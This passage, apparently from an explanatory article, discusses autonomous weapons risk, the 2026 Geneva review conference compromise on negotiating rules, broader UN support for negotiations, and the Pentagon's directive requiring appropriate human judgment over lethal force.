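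Other researchers make a more modest claim than Aguirre's. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, say that superintelligence has recently received much more attention than autonomous weapons, although the danger from the weapons is nearer and requires fewer assumptions about future technology. Founders Pledge, in its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, calls the risks of AI-enabled warfare under-studied and under-funded, and warns that military AI could make a war between great powers more likely. On this view, autonomous weapons matter because they could set off larger disasters, so work on them need not compete with work on advanced AI.

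### What governments have agreed

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever weapons they use. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that states still have no specific rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

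Countries in the convention met in Geneva in November 2026 for its Seventh Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on new rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted a binding text within a year. Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, according to KPBS. The delegates finished at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

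Under their compromise, a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reported. Campaigners were much less pleased. In WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, Max Tegmark complained that states had merely agreed to keep talking, for the 14th year.

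The convention has 128 member countries and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Support for negotiations is much broader than the result suggests. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument covering these weapons. Those states could negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of the mine ban did in the 1990s. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and a robot treaty without them would not cover some of the armies most likely to leave large numbers of robots behind.

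The outcome is also relevant to the dispute over precedent. Six years after Aguirre called autonomous weapons the easiest opportunity for military powers to cooperate on AI, those powers had not agreed on any binding rule. Either he underestimated how much armies want these weapons, or agreement on more advanced AI will be harder still, or both.

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive, reissued in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though some types are exempt. The policy is looser than Aguirre described in 2020, when he wrote that the US largely disallowed fully autonomous lethal weapons.

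Under the directive, these weapons should also finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions. After human extinction, no one could give those instructions, so a weapon that followed this rule would not keep fighting in a machine war beyond those limits.
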